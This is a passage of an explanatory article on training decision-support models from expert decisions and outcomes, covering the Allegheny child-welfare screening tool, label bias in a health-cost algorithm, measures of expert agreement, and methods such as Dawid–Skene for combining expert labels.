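# Learning from expert decisions: when can a model's reliance on human judgement be trusted?

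## What does a model learn from people's decisions and from outcomes?

A decision-support model is a statistical model that gives predictions to a professional, who then decides what to do. Hospitals use such models to find patients for extra care, courts use them when judges choose between detention and release, and child-protection agencies use them to sort reports of abuse and neglect. Developers build these models from past cases, for which an agency usually has records of both what the professional decided and what happened to the person afterwards.

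Developers tend to keep the outcomes and discard the decisions. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) attribute this to a belief that outcomes are more reliable and to the cost of having several experts assess each case. They argue that past decisions hold knowledge that the outcomes miss. If they are right, a model should rely on human judgement to some extent, though it is hard to determine when that reliance is safe.

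Human judgement enters these systems at several points, all of which are present at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016.

### One call, from report to score

Suppose a teacher phones to report that a pupil seems neglected. A call worker takes down the allegation, checks the details with the teacher and against official records, and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The worker then looks up the names in the county's data warehouse, whose records include earlier child-welfare contacts, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health services. The tool uses these records to compute a score between 1 and 20.

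The call worker then decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a caseworker to the home, or screen it out. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes how the score affects this choice. If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 is in the household, the worker sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. For reports in between, the worker sees the number and chooses freely. The caseworker who visits the home never sees the score.

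The visit may lead to nothing, to services for the family, or in the worst cases to a judge ordering the child's removal. Two years after the call, the county can look up whether the child was removed, and this becomes the label, the answer the model learns to predict. Developers pair the label with what the databases held on the day of the call, fit a model to many such pairs, and install it at the hotline, where it scores new reports.

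Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) document the second version of the model in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They started with 82,211 records, one for each child on each call between April 2010 and July 2014, before the county had any such tool. They kept the 45,801 records in which the county investigated, fitted the model on about 70 per cent of those and tested it on the rest. The model they chose uses 126 of the 451 candidate variables.

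### Two labels and two models

De-Arteaga and colleagues define four useful terms. The expert decision, D, is what the professional did, so D = 1 if the call worker screened the report in. The observed outcome, Y, is the later event that serves as the label, so Y = 1 if the child went into out-of-home care within 730 days. The construct of interest is what the call worker is trying to judge, whether the child is at risk, which is not recorded in any database. The construct gap is the difference between the construct and the label.

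A developer who has records of both D and Y can train two different models on the same recorded facts, X. A decision model estimates P(D = 1 | X), the probability that a call worker would screen in a report like this one. An outcome model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a report like this one ends in placement. The two estimates can differ widely. For a family with a history of substance abuse but no sign of immediate danger, call workers might nearly always screen in the report so that someone visits, and the child might nearly always stay at home. The decision model might then give 0.95 and the outcome model 0.05, and both would be working correctly. Allegheny's tool is an outcome model. De-Arteaga and colleagues later tested a blend of the two on the county's records.

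It is tempting to ask which of the two labels is the true one, and the answer is neither.

Call workers make mistakes. Together they make more than 80 screening decisions a day, often with little information, and the county found that different workers decided inconsistently. It also reports that, before the tool was introduced, nearly half of the cases at the bottom of the risk scale were investigated, while a quarter of those at the top were not. But "risk" here is the model's own score, which predicts placement. Some of the apparent errors may be cases where the worker heard something worrying on the phone that wasn't in the databases, or saw a danger that a visit could deal with without removing a child. We can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement was error and how much was due to the construct gap.

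Placement is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it records the decision of a caseworker and a judge to put a child in foster care. Vaithianathan and colleagues admit that critics have a point, and that the model may be predicting "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying danger. The county's public description is less careful. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model is trained on placement as a proxy for harm.

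Still, some proxies are better than others, and the developers did compare. The first version of the tool also included a model of whether someone would report a screened-out child again. They dropped it. Repeat calls can come from a custody dispute, and referrals are the most racially disproportionate step in the whole process. High scores from that model also struck the screening staff as a poor guide to which cases needed investigating. (So the call workers' judgement helped to choose the label, even though their decisions were never used as one.)

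The developers then checked the placement score against hospital records. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital or emergency visit for injury. The developers used cancer as a placebo because abuse does not cause it, and found an odds ratio of 1.23, statistically indistinguishable from no link. Placement does seem to carry real information about danger to children, but the results are a little less clear than the developers' summary suggests. The link with injury was weaker for Black children (1.41, against 1.89 for others), and the placebo test failed among non-Black children, whose high-risk referrals were also linked to cancer (1.68).

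### Calibration and AUC

Calibration is one of two common measures of how good a model like this is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose it gives each of 200 calls a 0.30 probability of ending in placement. If 60 of them do, the model is calibrated at that level; if 90 do, its probabilities there are too low. A calibrated model can still be useless for telling calls apart. For example, if 15 per cent of all calls end in placement, a model that assigns 0.15 to every call is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which calls are more likely to end that way.

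AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model distinguishes cases that end in placement from cases that do not. It is the chance that, given one randomly chosen case of each kind, the model gives the higher score to the one that ended in placement. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The second Allegheny model scored about 0.76, so it puts roughly three in four such pairs in the right order. (The figure published for the first version was too high because siblings had been split between the training and test data.) AUC does not depend on the size of the probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. It is also little help in interpreting a single score. Around 55 per cent of the referrals that received the top score of 20 ended in placement.

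Both numbers measure how well a model's predictions match its label. If a decision model is very well calibrated, call workers screen in 95 out of 100 cases it scores at 0.95, but its calibration doesn't show whether they should have.

### When health costs stood in for health needs

American hospitals provide a clear example of the effects of a construct gap. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are scarce, so a commercial algorithm scores patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a system in which patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while other patients above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

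The programme was for people with great health needs, but the algorithm's label was next year's total medical cost. It predicted cost well for both racial groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records, which showed that at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes care harder to get, and to mistrust and discrimination in the care itself. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm gave them lower scores, although it did not use race as an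 input.

A simulation estimated the size of the effect by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients near the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Each model predicted the outcomes the others were trained on reasonably well, which is why a bad label can go unnoticed. But Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7 per cent when it was flare-ups of chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined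 cost with health, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

This case turned out better than most because the researchers had a second record that was closer to the construct. Without one, the natural remedy of giving the model more data can make its predictions of the construct worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines the use of arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That person will probably also offend less in future, provided neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions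 of crime.

They prove more generally that, if a variable enters the model linearly, it does this when it is linked to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, with the other inputs held fixed. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and more data helps. Which case applies depends on how the variable relates to the true outcome, which nobody recorded.

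### Outcomes that the decision changes or hides

An expert's decision can also change the outcome that the model learns from. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a caseworker's visit may itself reduce the danger to a child. Suppose that 40 of 100 similar families would lose a child to foster care if left alone, but only 10 do when a caseworker visits and arranges help. A model trained on the records of visited families will give such families a probability of 0.10, which is perfectly calibrated for families who get a visit. If the county then treats 0.10 as low risk and stops visiting, the rate will rise to 40 in 100. A decision can instead make a bad outcome more likely. A doctor who expects a patient to do badly may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then appears in the data to confirm the doctor's expectation.

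The decision can also prevent the outcome from being recorded, a problem known as selective labels. When a call worker screens out a report, nobody investigates it or learns what an investigation would have led to. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore had to set aside 36,410 of their 82,211 records. Their model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of placement among reports that call workers chose to investigate, but the hotline uses it to score every incoming report. For kinds of report that workers almost always dismissed, the model has hardly any outcomes to learn from, and methods for estimating the missing outcomes need assumptions of their own.

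### Three meanings of trusting human judgement

People who say that a model should, or shouldn't, rely on human judgement may have any of three questions in mind, and evidence on one is often presented as evidence on another.

One question is whether past decisions make good training labels. That depends on how the decision D relates to the construct of interest. For example, a call worker's decision to screen in a case may or may not be a better sign that the child was at risk than the child's placement is, depending on the kind of case. Collecting more decisions won't show which is better. That requires knowledge from outside the data about what the experts knew and what they tended to get wrong.

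Another question is whether a model predicts call workers' decisions reliably. Calibration and AUC are the right tools for this statistical question, but a confident prediction may reflect the habits of a single worker who happened to take most calls of that kind. A model can also predict decisions reliably when the decisions are terrible. If every call worker dismissed every report about teenagers, a decision model would predict the dismissals almost perfectly.

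The remaining question is whether the person who reviews the model's output improves the result. That person may know things that no training record contains, such as how frightened the caller sounded, so their review could be valuable even where past decisions make poor labels. Reviewers may also take little notice of the model. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and considered extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on history and didn't account for context, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. The transcripts can't show whether the children were better off as a result.

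Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments in the care-management programme, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random within each band of the flawed score would have made that share 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

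## How often do experts agree, and how should their labels be weighted?

A developer training a model on expert decisions soon finds that experts decide the same case differently. Suppose three doctors look at one scan and two of them see a tumour. The label could be the majority's answer, "tumour", the answer of the best doctor, or the share of doctors who saw a tumour, two-thirds. Each label would produce a different model, and the right choice depends on how much the experts disagree and why.

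### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. It can look impressive for no good reason: if nearly all cases are harmless, two people who hardly read them will still match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each expert said yes at their usual rate but at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

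Suppose two call workers read the same 100 reports and each screens in 40. Both screen in 30 of the same reports, both screen out another 50, and they split on the other 20, so raw agreement is 80 per cent. By chance, both would screen in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of reports and both would screen out 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the workers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

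Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It finds the share of all expert pairs that agree on each case, then averages over cases. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the group as a whole used each answer. *Inter-rater reliability of needle EMG pattern classification among physicians* gives the figures for 19 physicians who sorted 30 recordings of muscle activity into normal, muscle disease and nerve disease. They used the three labels 33, 23 and 44 per cent of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.354. Observed agreement was 0.729, so Fleiss' kappa was (0.729 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354), or 0.58. Individual physicians' kappas, measured against a consensus answer, ranged from 0.29 to 0.90, a spread that the group figure doesn't show.

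Kappa tends to fall when one answer is rare. *The Prevalence, Predictors, and Health Consequences of Disagreement in Reports* compares what mothers and their partners reported about physical maltreatment of their child. In 5,420 of 5,799 pairs both reported none, in 46 both reported some, and in 333 they differed. Raw agreement is 94 per cent, but kappa is 0.19. Vial, Assink and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, attribute such low values to a fault in the statistic, and prefer a coefficient by Kilem Gwet that depends less on how rare the answer is.

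A high overall agreement coefficient can hide disagreement about the rare answer, even when that answer is the one that matters. At least one parent reported maltreatment in 379 families, but both did in only 12 per cent of those. The couples agreed about its absence but hardly at all about its presence. It is safer to publish agreement on positive cases separately. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports this figure for clinicians who labelled X-rays in two rounds. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.94 on a measure adjusted for rarity, but 0.38 on positive findings.

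### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

An expert can be consistent and still disagree with other experts. A doctor who always applies the same unusual rule, for example, will disagree with everyone else. A doctor whose answers depend on tiredness or on the previous patient will also disagree with colleagues, but because of inconsistency.

To separate the two, researchers show people the same cases again once they have had time to forget their answers. Vial and colleagues asked Dutch child-welfare professionals to assess four case descriptions with a structured questionnaire, and then to repeat the exercise at least three months later. The professionals partly recognised the cases but mostly did not remember what they had answered. On the questionnaire's risk items, agreement between professionals was generally moderate, while each professional's agreement with their own earlier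 answers was substantial or better. (The overall risk category did much better, with near-perfect agreement between professionals, but a fixed formula computes that category from the items, so small differences can disappear on the way.)

Medical readers also agree with themselves more than with each other. In *Ultrasound-based deep learning model as an assistant improves the diagnosis*, six doctors read ultrasound images of ovarian tumours, with an average kappa of 0.75 for agreement with themselves and 0.61 for agreement with each other. The gap was wider for benign tumours, at 0.62 and 0.38. *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction* reports an even wider gap for ratings of image quality, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.95 when readers repeated their own ratings and between −0.04 and 0.71 for pairs of readers. Much of this disagreement comes from stable differences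 in standards, so asking the same doctor for a second label would do little to remove it.

Child-welfare workers also differ in how strict they are. In *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making* (Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo, 2025), 49 Norwegian workers read ten fictitious but realistic cases and rated the care each child was receiving from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Reliability, measured by Gwet's coefficient, was 0.50, and on some cases the ratings looked almost as if they had been picked at random from the scale.

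Of the variation, 24.7 per cent was what the researchers call level noise, meaning that some workers were harsher overall than others. They call the rest pattern noise, where a worker is harsher than colleagues on one case and milder on the next. Since each worker gave each case only one such rating, pattern noise must also include any inconsistency a worker would have shown when rating the same case again. Six months later, 44 workers rated separate concerns, such as drug use or violence, and the researchers averaged these ratings. Reliability was 0.54, and chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier figure.

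Experts can disagree even when they have the same information. *The national child protection alert system in New Zealand* reports a test in which 18 hospital child-protection teams assessed the same 25 standardised cases. The teams accepted between 48 and 96 per cent of the cases for an alert, though the middle half of teams accepted between 73 and 89 per cent.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are deciding. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, five experts on diabetic foot ulcers independently agreed on the risk category of all 20 patients, but they were unanimous on how to refer only 11 of them. A developer who measured agreement on risk and then trained a model on referrals would greatly overestimate how much the experts agreed on the training labels.

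### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how disagreement between experts' labels affects the models trained on them. They drew 60 hourly patient records at random from the intensive-care system of the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each record held six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate. Eleven consultants independently graded how ill each patient was, from A for relatively stable to E for severe cardiovascular instability. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades.

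Fleiss' kappa was 0.383 on the Glasgow data. The researchers then ran the eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died there within the hour. The average pairwise kappa between models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed a little more about the patients who died than about those who left. A hospital that had hired a different consultant to label its data would have ended up with a noticeably different model. Some of that difference probably comes from the models' own errors, since a model trained on 60 records reproduces its consultant's labels only roughly.

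Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a model on the consultants' majority grade for each record, and it scored an F1 of 0.254 on the Bern patients. (With one answer per patient, the form of F1 they used is the share of patients the model got right.) They also measured how well a model could reproduce each consultant's grades on records held out from training, which they call learnability. The eleven scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 reached an F1 of 0.438. They advise developers to check learnability first and to drop experts whose labels a model can't reproduce.

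The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence for the advice. Half of the Bern patients died and half left alive, so a rule that graded everyone A would have scored 0.5 and beaten both models. The scores are this low because the researchers read A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death, and counted every B, C or D as wrong. A model could therefore do better by using A and E more often. Of the three consultants with highly learnable labels (C2, C4 and C8), C2 and C4 also had the two models that most often correctly gave an A to patients who left alive. The filter may therefore have selected consultants who gave more As rather than consultants with better judgement.

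In a further experiment, which had a similar result, the researchers averaged five hours of predicted grades for each of 1,064 Bern patients and tried different cut-offs for converting the averages into predictions. With strict cut-offs, which again penalised middling grades, learnability correlated with better results in Bern (0.64). With looser ones, which counted an average of C or healthier as a prediction of discharge, the correlation was −0.51, and the filtered vote beat the full vote only slightly. Eleven consultants are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but if learnability is a test for good judgement, its correlation with results shouldn't change sign with the scoring rule.

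The filter also has a problem in principle, because a model can reproduce bad decisions as reliably as good ones. C2 and C8 both passed, yet the kappa between their models was only 0.27. C8 had given a C to 37 per cent of the Glasgow records, and C2 to 3 per cent. The filter can also exclude a good consultant who weighs the six values in combination and looks inconsistent only because 60 records are too few for a model to learn the pattern.

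Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They report that most of their models performed poorly, and they call for a larger study with more consultants and better-balanced grades. The more recent ultrasound, MRI and muscle-recording studies measured agreement but did not test the filter, so they don't settle whether it works. A low learnability score seems a good reason to talk to the expert, or to measure their consistency directly by showing them some records twice, but it isn't yet a good reason to discard their labels.

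### Counting votes and weighing them

Majority vote works well when the experts are about equally good and make their mistakes independently. If three such experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Majority vote works less well when the experts differ in skill, because it gives every expert's label the same weight.

Suppose an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time says that a child is at risk, while two experts who are each right 60 per cent of the time say the child is not. Suppose also that yes and no were equally likely beforehand and that the experts err independently. If the true answer is yes, the chance of getting these three replies is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the label should be yes even though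 most of the experts said no.

This calculation gives each expert's vote a weight of log(r / (1 − r)), where r is the expert's accuracy. The weights are 2.20 for the better expert and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six of the weaker experts to outvote the better one. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one child in ten is at risk, the same three replies give a probability of 0.31.

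*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to decide how many opinions a case needs. The program collects opinions from two experts, then collects more until the probability of the leading answer passes a threshold. On a set of tweets about the weather, it reached 88 per cent accuracy with an average of six opinions per item, whereas a fixed panel needed twelve. The method is meant for medical screening, but its medical test used six neural networks in place of doctors.

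### Estimating reliability without the answers

All of this requires knowing the 0.9 and the 0.6, and usually nobody does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the answers alone, using patient records as an example.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set the model out in full. Every case i has a true class that nobody observes. A number π_k gives the share of cases in class k, and θ_j,k,l is the probability that expert j answers l when the truth is k. Once the truth is fixed, the experts answer independently. The probability of all the recorded answers y is then

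Pr(y) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j,k,y_ij

and the method looks for the values of π and θ that make this as large as possible. With yes-or-no answers, each expert has just two rates to estimate: how often they say yes when the truth is yes, and how often they say yes when the truth is no. The search alternates between guessing the truth and grading the experts:

1. Give each case a rough probability of yes, such as the share of experts who said yes.
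2. Treat those probabilities as correct and compute the rates. An expert's yes rate on true-yes cases is the sum of the probabilities of the cases to which they said yes, divided by the sum over all cases. A case with a probability of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a yes case and one-third of a no case.
3. Use the new rates to recompute each case's probability, by the same multiplication as in the example of the three experts.
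4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round for three experts, A, B and C, and ten cases. A is never the odd one out, but B and C each are twice, once in each of the middle rows.

| Answers | Cases | Starting probability of yes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three say yes | 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A and one colleague say yes | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| A and one colleague say no | 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
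| All three say no | 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Step 2 estimates A's accuracy at 87 per cent and B's and C's at 80 per cent. Step 3 therefore moves the disputed cases towards A's answers, which raises A's estimated accuracy to 94 per cent in the next round, then 97, and eventually close to 100, all from ten cases. Pullin and colleagues warn that the standard procedure often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software instead starts from a weak assumption about each expert, equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings per class with 60 per cent of them correct.

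Agreement between two experts is not enough to estimate how accurate each one is, because many pairs of accuracies produce the same rate of agreement. With three experts, each pair's agreement rate puts a separate constraint on the accuracies. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that estimation requires three or more experts whose answers carry some information and whose errors are independent given the truth. Even then, a run of the estimation procedure can end at a solution that isn't the best available. We also have to assume that the experts are better than chance, because swapping every yes and no in the hidden truth would fit their answers equally well.

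Dawid–Skene can clearly outperform a vote when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3 per cent of the true labels, a simpler reliability-weighted vote 88.1 per cent, and Dawid–Skene 94.4 per cent. Replacing the two bad annotators with mediocre ones cut Dawid–Skene's lead to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The lead grew to about 9 or 10 points when annotators made different errors on different classes, which a simple vote cannot correct.

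### When experts make the same mistakes

Real experts share textbooks, teachers and habits, so their errors are often not independent. This can drastically affect Dawid–Skene. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and expert A is right 90 per cent of the time. Experts B and C trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. In 100 cases, A disagrees with them in 34 and is right in 27 of those.

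The estimates that best fit this record are that B and C are always right and A is right 66 per cent of the time. The combined labels therefore always match B and C and are right in 70 cases, whereas A alone would have been right in 90. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the wrong estimates fit the experts' answers perfectly.

Partial overlap causes similar but milder damage. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests, which here stand in for the experts, on 500 people. Four blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, while a bacterial culture erred independently and almost never gave a false alarm. An analysis that assumed all five tests erred independently wrongly attributed false alarms to the culture. Its 95 per cent intervals for the culture's specificity,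 the share of uninfected people who test negative, contained the true value in only 8 per cent of the simulations. Allowing for the shared misses raised that to 97 per cent.

The correction requires a decision about which errors the tests share. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed results from 320 Thai patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated that culture detects 60 per cent of infections if the blood tests can share errors on infected patients, 74 per cent if they can share errors on uninfected patients, and 67 per cent if they can share errors on both. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an alternative that includes terms for the errors shared by pairs of tests and shrinks those terms when nobody knows which pairs matter.

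Some cases are also hard for everybody, so even unconnected experts tend to get the same ones wrong. GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), accounts for this by giving each case its own difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the expert's ability and β is how easy the case is. An expert whose ability is 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

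When experts are unanimous more often than independent errors would predict, they may be making the same mistakes. In the melioidosis data, models that allowed correlated errors in only one pair of blood tests predicted too few patients with five positive or five negative results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same pattern in a panel of nine AI models that graded text. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. An error that every expert shares is worse, because it can't be detected from their answers.

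### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Majority vote and Dawid–Skene both assume that each case has one right answer. A developer can drop that assumption and use the spread of opinion as the label. If one expert says yes and two say no, the label is one-third, and the model does best in training by predicting one-third for similar cases.

The one-third is the share of experts who would say the child is at risk, while the 0.8 that the weighted vote gave for the same three replies is the probability that the child is at risk, given the experts' accuracy.

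*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured what models gain from learning how people's answers are split. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained one set of models on the majority answer and another on the full split, for example 62, 25 and 13 per cent. Both sets picked the most popular answer about equally often (77 and 78 per cent). The models trained on the split were much better at identifying which pairs people disagree about. Their uncertainty correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.64, against 0.49 for the models trained on the majority answer. Softening every majority label by a fixed amount did not achieve this, since it makes clear cases look as doubtful as contested ones.

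With three annotators per item, Kohli's models achieved about half of the possible improvement in spotting contested items. They needed 20 to 50 annotators per item to achieve nearly all of it. Few hospitals or child-protection agencies could ask that many professionals about each case.

Kohli also ran Dawid–Skene on ratings of whether content was safe. In a dataset where more than 100 people rated each item, the method assigned 98 per cent of the items to one class with over 99 per cent confidence, by estimating that the raters recognised safe items hardly better than by guessing. If the raters really held different views of what is safe, the method wrongly treated their disagreement as incompetence. Kohli accepts that the comparison can't show which explanation is correct, because it used the raw spread of opinion as the standard.

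Experts can also report their own uncertainty. Suppose two experts each put a risk at between 40 and 60 per cent, while two others put it at 10 to 20 and at 80 to 90 per cent. Both pairs average 50 per cent, but the first two are unsure and agree, while the others are confident and disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets* (Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by splitting the variance of the combined label into two parts. One is the average squared width of the intervals divided by 12, and the other is the variance of their midpoints. These are 0.0033 and 0 for the unsure pair, and 0.0008 and 0.1225 for the confident pair.

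The researchers tested this on 404 satellite scenes for which up to three national ice services had charted the sea ice. Keeping the intervals reduced the average error by 31 per cent compared with using single-valued labels. But the model did not learn to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by itself, so they had to add a term to the training objective that rewarded it for doing so.

### Noise, or a case with no settled answer

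Nordmo and colleagues treat any variation between workers who read the same file as error. A good argument for this is that a family shouldn't face an investigation because a strict worker happened to take the call. This argument is about fairness, and it holds even if neither worker is mistaken. Someone building labels also needs to know whether there is a right answer that some of the experts have missed.

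When experts disagree, there is often a right answer. A tumour is malignant or it isn't, and a biopsy can usually show which. If doctors disagree about the scan, at least one of them is wrong, so it makes sense to estimate who tends to be right, and better still to check those estimates against biopsies. If a doctor's own answer changes from one reading to the next, that part of the disagreement is noise, and averaging several readings will reduce it.

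Other disagreements arise because the experts have too little information. One of the Norwegian cases was a brief referral from a kindergarten that described a child's worrying behaviour and little else. Workers who rated it differently may have made different guesses about what was missing. The file doesn't show how the child was living, and no way of weighting the votes can supply that information. A label that keeps the spread of ratings at least doesn't train the model to be confident about such cases.

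Experts would still disagree in some cases even if they had all the information, because they disagree about what to do. Nordmo and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which professionals read the same case, and 62 per cent recommended keeping the family together while 38 per cent recommended separation. Both groups used similar kinds of argument but weighted them differently. If the majority answer is used as the label, the view of the 62 per cent becomes the model's rule for all such families, although no one with the authority to set that rule chose it.

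Experts can also disagree because some are stricter than others. Two call workers may rank a hundred reports in the same order and differ only in their threshold for a visit. Dawid–Skene would estimate a high false-alarm rate for the stricter one or a high miss rate for the milder one, depending on what their colleagues do. The threshold is for the agency to decide, since it has to weigh unnecessary visits against missed abuse. It could set the threshold openly and use the workers' decisions only to rank reports.

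Telling these situations apart requires several experts' answers to the same cases, as does every method described here for combining labels. But a hotline's records normally hold only one call worker's decision for each report, so agreement has to be inferred from similar cases. One way to do this is to check how much a prediction changes when one worker's past decisions are given slightly more weight.

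## Can agreement be inferred when each case had only one expert?

De-Arteaga and colleagues designed a method for records with only one decision per case. They want to find the cases that another expert would probably have decided the same way, so that a model can learn from experts in those cases and from outcomes in the rest. The method first looks for cases whose decision is easy to predict, then checks whether the prediction depends on the decisions of many experts or of only one or two.

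### Decisions that a model can predict

The first step needs a calibrated decision model. De-Arteaga and colleagues select the cases to which it gives a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. These are the candidates for the high-agreement set, the cases in which they infer that experts would agree.

The model predicts what some worker would do, whoever took the call, so it isn't obvious that its predictions carry any information about agreement. The connection depends on how cases reach experts. Among reports with the same recorded facts x, the probability of screening in is an average over workers:

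P(D = 1 | x) = Σ_h P(h | x) × P(D = 1 | x, h)

Here P(h | x) is the share of such reports that go to worker h, and P(D = 1 | x, h) is how often worker h screens them in. If the hotline assigns calls at random, the average covers the whole staff, and an average close to 1 limits how much the workers can disagree. With ten workers who take equal shares, an average of 0.95 means that every worker screens in at least half of these reports. But with 40 workers, one could dismiss every such report and the average could still be 0.975.

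The inference fails when one expert sees most cases of a particular kind. For example, if only one call worker speaks Spanish, takes nearly all the Spanish calls and screens in 98 per cent of them, the model will learn to predict about 0.98 for such calls. The prediction will be well calibrated, but it will describe one person's habit, and the records will contain almost no evidence of what colleagues would have done. The second step of the method is meant to detect this.

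### How much agreement does 0.95 imply?

Random assignment alone isn't enough to infer how often two experts would agree. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, study the same problem in the US immigration courts, where one judge decides each asylum application. They point out that two judges who each grant asylum half of the time might always agree, never agree, or agree half of the time. All three are compatible with the records because the two judges never decide the same application.

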